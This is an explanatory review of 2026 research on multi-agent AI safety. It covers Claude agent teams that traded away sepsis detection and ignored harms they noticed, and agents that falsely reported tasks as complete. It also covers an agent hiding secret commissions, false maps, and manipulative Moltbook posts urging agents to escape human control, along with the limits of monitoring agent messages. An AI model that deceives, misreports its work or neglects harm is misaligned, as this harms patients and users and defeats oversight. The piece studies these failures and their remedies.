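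*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them to meet the first goal. That would bring the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to compromise on one of the goals.

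The teams compromised more on safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 35 to 36 points for two Opus models and 5 points or less for the other two models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models.

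The researchers then changed how the teams were organised.

| Change to the team | Effect on safety |
|---|---|
| A safety lead who may edit any file, plus a safety document from the manager | Close to a single agent in nearly every case |
| The safety lead alone | Often helped, but not with every model |
| The safety document alone | Modest and inconsistent |
| A group chat | Partly helped two models with sepsis |
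| Reviews of each coder's work, even with a focus on safety | Unreliable |
| A duty to report safety concerns to the manager | Ineffective with sepsis |
| Telling every coder that they are responsible for safety | Ineffective with sepsis |

A duty to report problems doesn't help if nobody finds them, and coders working on separate parts often never ran the whole program on real data. Those who did notice harm sometimes ignored it, made excuses for it or left it for someone else to deal with. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

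To test the explanation, they recorded whether any agent in a run tested the whole program, whether any noticed harm, and whether any tried to fix it. In the sepsis task, the single agent's average advantage over the team fell from 24 points to 4 when they compared runs that matched on all three measures. The safety document's benefit hardly changed, so the document probably worked by making the coders more cautious.

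This is suggestive, but another Claude model did the recording and knew each program's final results before reading the transcripts. That could have made it more likely to find neglect in runs that had gone badly, although it had to quote evidence for each label. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The lead could also change the code without persuading anyone, so authority may have mattered more than communication. In a third experiment, on consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the ethics score of Claude Opus 4.1's team above the single agent's. All of this evidence comes from Claude models, and none of the agents had a reason to hide a problem from the others.

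### What a readable channel can and can't show

Messages in human language are the easiest to supervise, but a clear message can still be false. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which agents often described a task as complete without having done it, so someone reading only the messages would think the work was done. Explanations can mislead too. In one of Li and colleagues' role-plays, an agent earning secret commissions told the user it recommended expensive brands for their quality.

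Learned symbols are harder to read, though researchers can recover some of their meaning. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) describes a program that groups messages about images by a property of the image, such as its shapes. It looks for symbols that stay the same within a group and discards those that are the same in every message.

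The program was tested on networks that describe pictures of two shapes. In one code, seven of the ten symbols never changed. When the other three were all "10", the picture contained two different filled shapes. The program found no symbol for where the shapes were relative to each other. The program is useful for supervision because it can reveal what a code leaves out.

The method worked less well on a code for photographs, where a whole string of symbols could stand for one idea, such as skateboarding, with no smaller parts to interpret. Receivers picked the right photograph about 95% of the time, compared with 24% to 36% for the pictures of shapes. The most successful codes were the least structured, but the two sets of images differ too much to conclude that success made the codes hard to read. The program can also find only properties that a person has thought to list.

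Some systems pass one model's internal numbers directly to another instead of sending messages. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 such projects. The numbers may represent single words, the model's intermediate results, or its stored working memory of everything it has read. Passing them directly can save time and preserve alternatives that the sender would otherwise leave out, but people can't read the numbers without special tools.

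Liu reports evidence that checking only the accompanying text can miss tampering with the stored memory. Cryptographic checks caught the recorded changes, but they can only show that nobody altered the data on the way, not that the sender meant well. Liu suggests sending a short readable statement with the numbers and binding the two cryptographically. A signature still can't show that the statement accurately describes the numbers, which is the harder problem. Liu recommends human language when people need to review messages or when different organisations are involved.

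### Rewarding influence, and the evidence from Moltbook

Designers should be wary of rewarding agents for influence, because a formula like the one Jaques and colleagues used can reward misleading messages as much as helpful ones. So far this danger is inferred from the formula, and they did not observe it.

The closest evidence from deployed agents comes from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and lets them vote on each other's posts. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied 27,269 agents there over nine days. They used pattern matching to flag posts that attacked or tried to manipulate other agents. The flagged posts averaged a score of 309, compared with 51 for normal posts, and the researchers concluded that the platform rewards attacks.

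Four posts may account for much of that difference. All four urged agents to free themselves from human control or were otherwise labelled as manipulation, and their scores total about 2.77 million. Zhang and colleagues found 15,915 attacks in all. Even if each attack was a separate post, these four would account for 56% of the points, and the rest would average no more than 136 points each.

The scores are also doubtful. The top post had 730,718 upvotes, or about 27 for every agent in the study, and another post contained code to exploit a flaw in the voting system. Comment counts are better evidence that attacks attracted attention, averaging 8.0 compared with 3.8. But only 4.9% of responses complied with the attacks, while 7.5% warned about or reported them.

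Estimates of how common manipulation is on Moltbook depend on how it is defined. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) labelled 17.3% of 2.5 million posts and comments as manipulative, a category that includes appeals to fear and excessive affection. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) classified 6.3% of posts as propaganda. Ten agents wrote 24% of the political propaganda, and most replies to it were neither political nor propaganda. These figures aren't deception rates, because neither study tested whether the statements were false, whether the senders gained or whether any reader was worse off.

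It is also unclear how much of this the agents did on their own. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) examined this through the timing of posts. The software behind most agents activates them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person intervened. Among 9,838 agents with enough posts to analyze, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. None of the six viral episodes studied clearly began with an autonomous agent.

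The method may undercount autonomous agents because, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the platform changed its suggested interval from four hours to 30 minutes during that period. If an agent posted every four hours for one week and every half hour the next, the standard deviation of its intervals would be about 1.2 times their mean. Li's method counts any agent with a ratio above 1.0 as human-influenced, so it would count this one even if no human had intervened.

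Researchers also disagree about whether the agents learn from each other. This matters because reputation can discourage lying only if agents remember who misled them. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *MoltNet* that agents respond strongly to social rewards and enforce community norms. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) argues that individual agents have no lasting social memory and that apparent learning may be a short-term reaction to the text in front of them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, which leaves little opportunity for a reputation to form.

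All this evidence comes from one platform in its first weeks. It shows that agents can fill a public forum with manipulative text, but we can't tell from it how often autonomous agents deceive each other or whether the deception works.

### Do results from small games transfer?

A sceptic could object that none of the game results tell us much about deployed systems. In a game, the experimenter chooses the payoffs, the possible lies and often the agent's role. Real tasks are longer, and the motives in them are less obvious. Evidence from Moltbook, a live platform, supports this objection. Language-model agents in an earlier simulation formed relationships and organised social events, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found mostly shallow exchanges on Moltbook. They point out that designers of simulations give agents goals, memory and a social setting, which Moltbook's agents mostly lacked.

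The objection is right that rates don't carry over reliably from one task to another. The safety gap for Mythos Preview was the largest of five in one task and the smallest in the other, even though both were software tasks for the same kind of team. A low deception rate in a party game is therefore poor evidence that a purchasing agent will be honest.

But a cause or a remedy can carry over to other tasks even when a rate doesn't. The same remedy, a safety lead with a safety document, helped in both software tasks and with the consulting proposals. It only partly closed the gap for one model in the news task, so it isn't guaranteed to transfer.

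Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent learned to send false maps although nobody rewarded it for lying. The game was small, but the result is enough to show that we can't assume an agent will be honest just because it isn't rewarded for deceiving. Developers need to test a particular system to find out whether this happens there. They can keep the task the same, change only whether a false report would increase an agent's reward, and compare the agents' reports with their logs.
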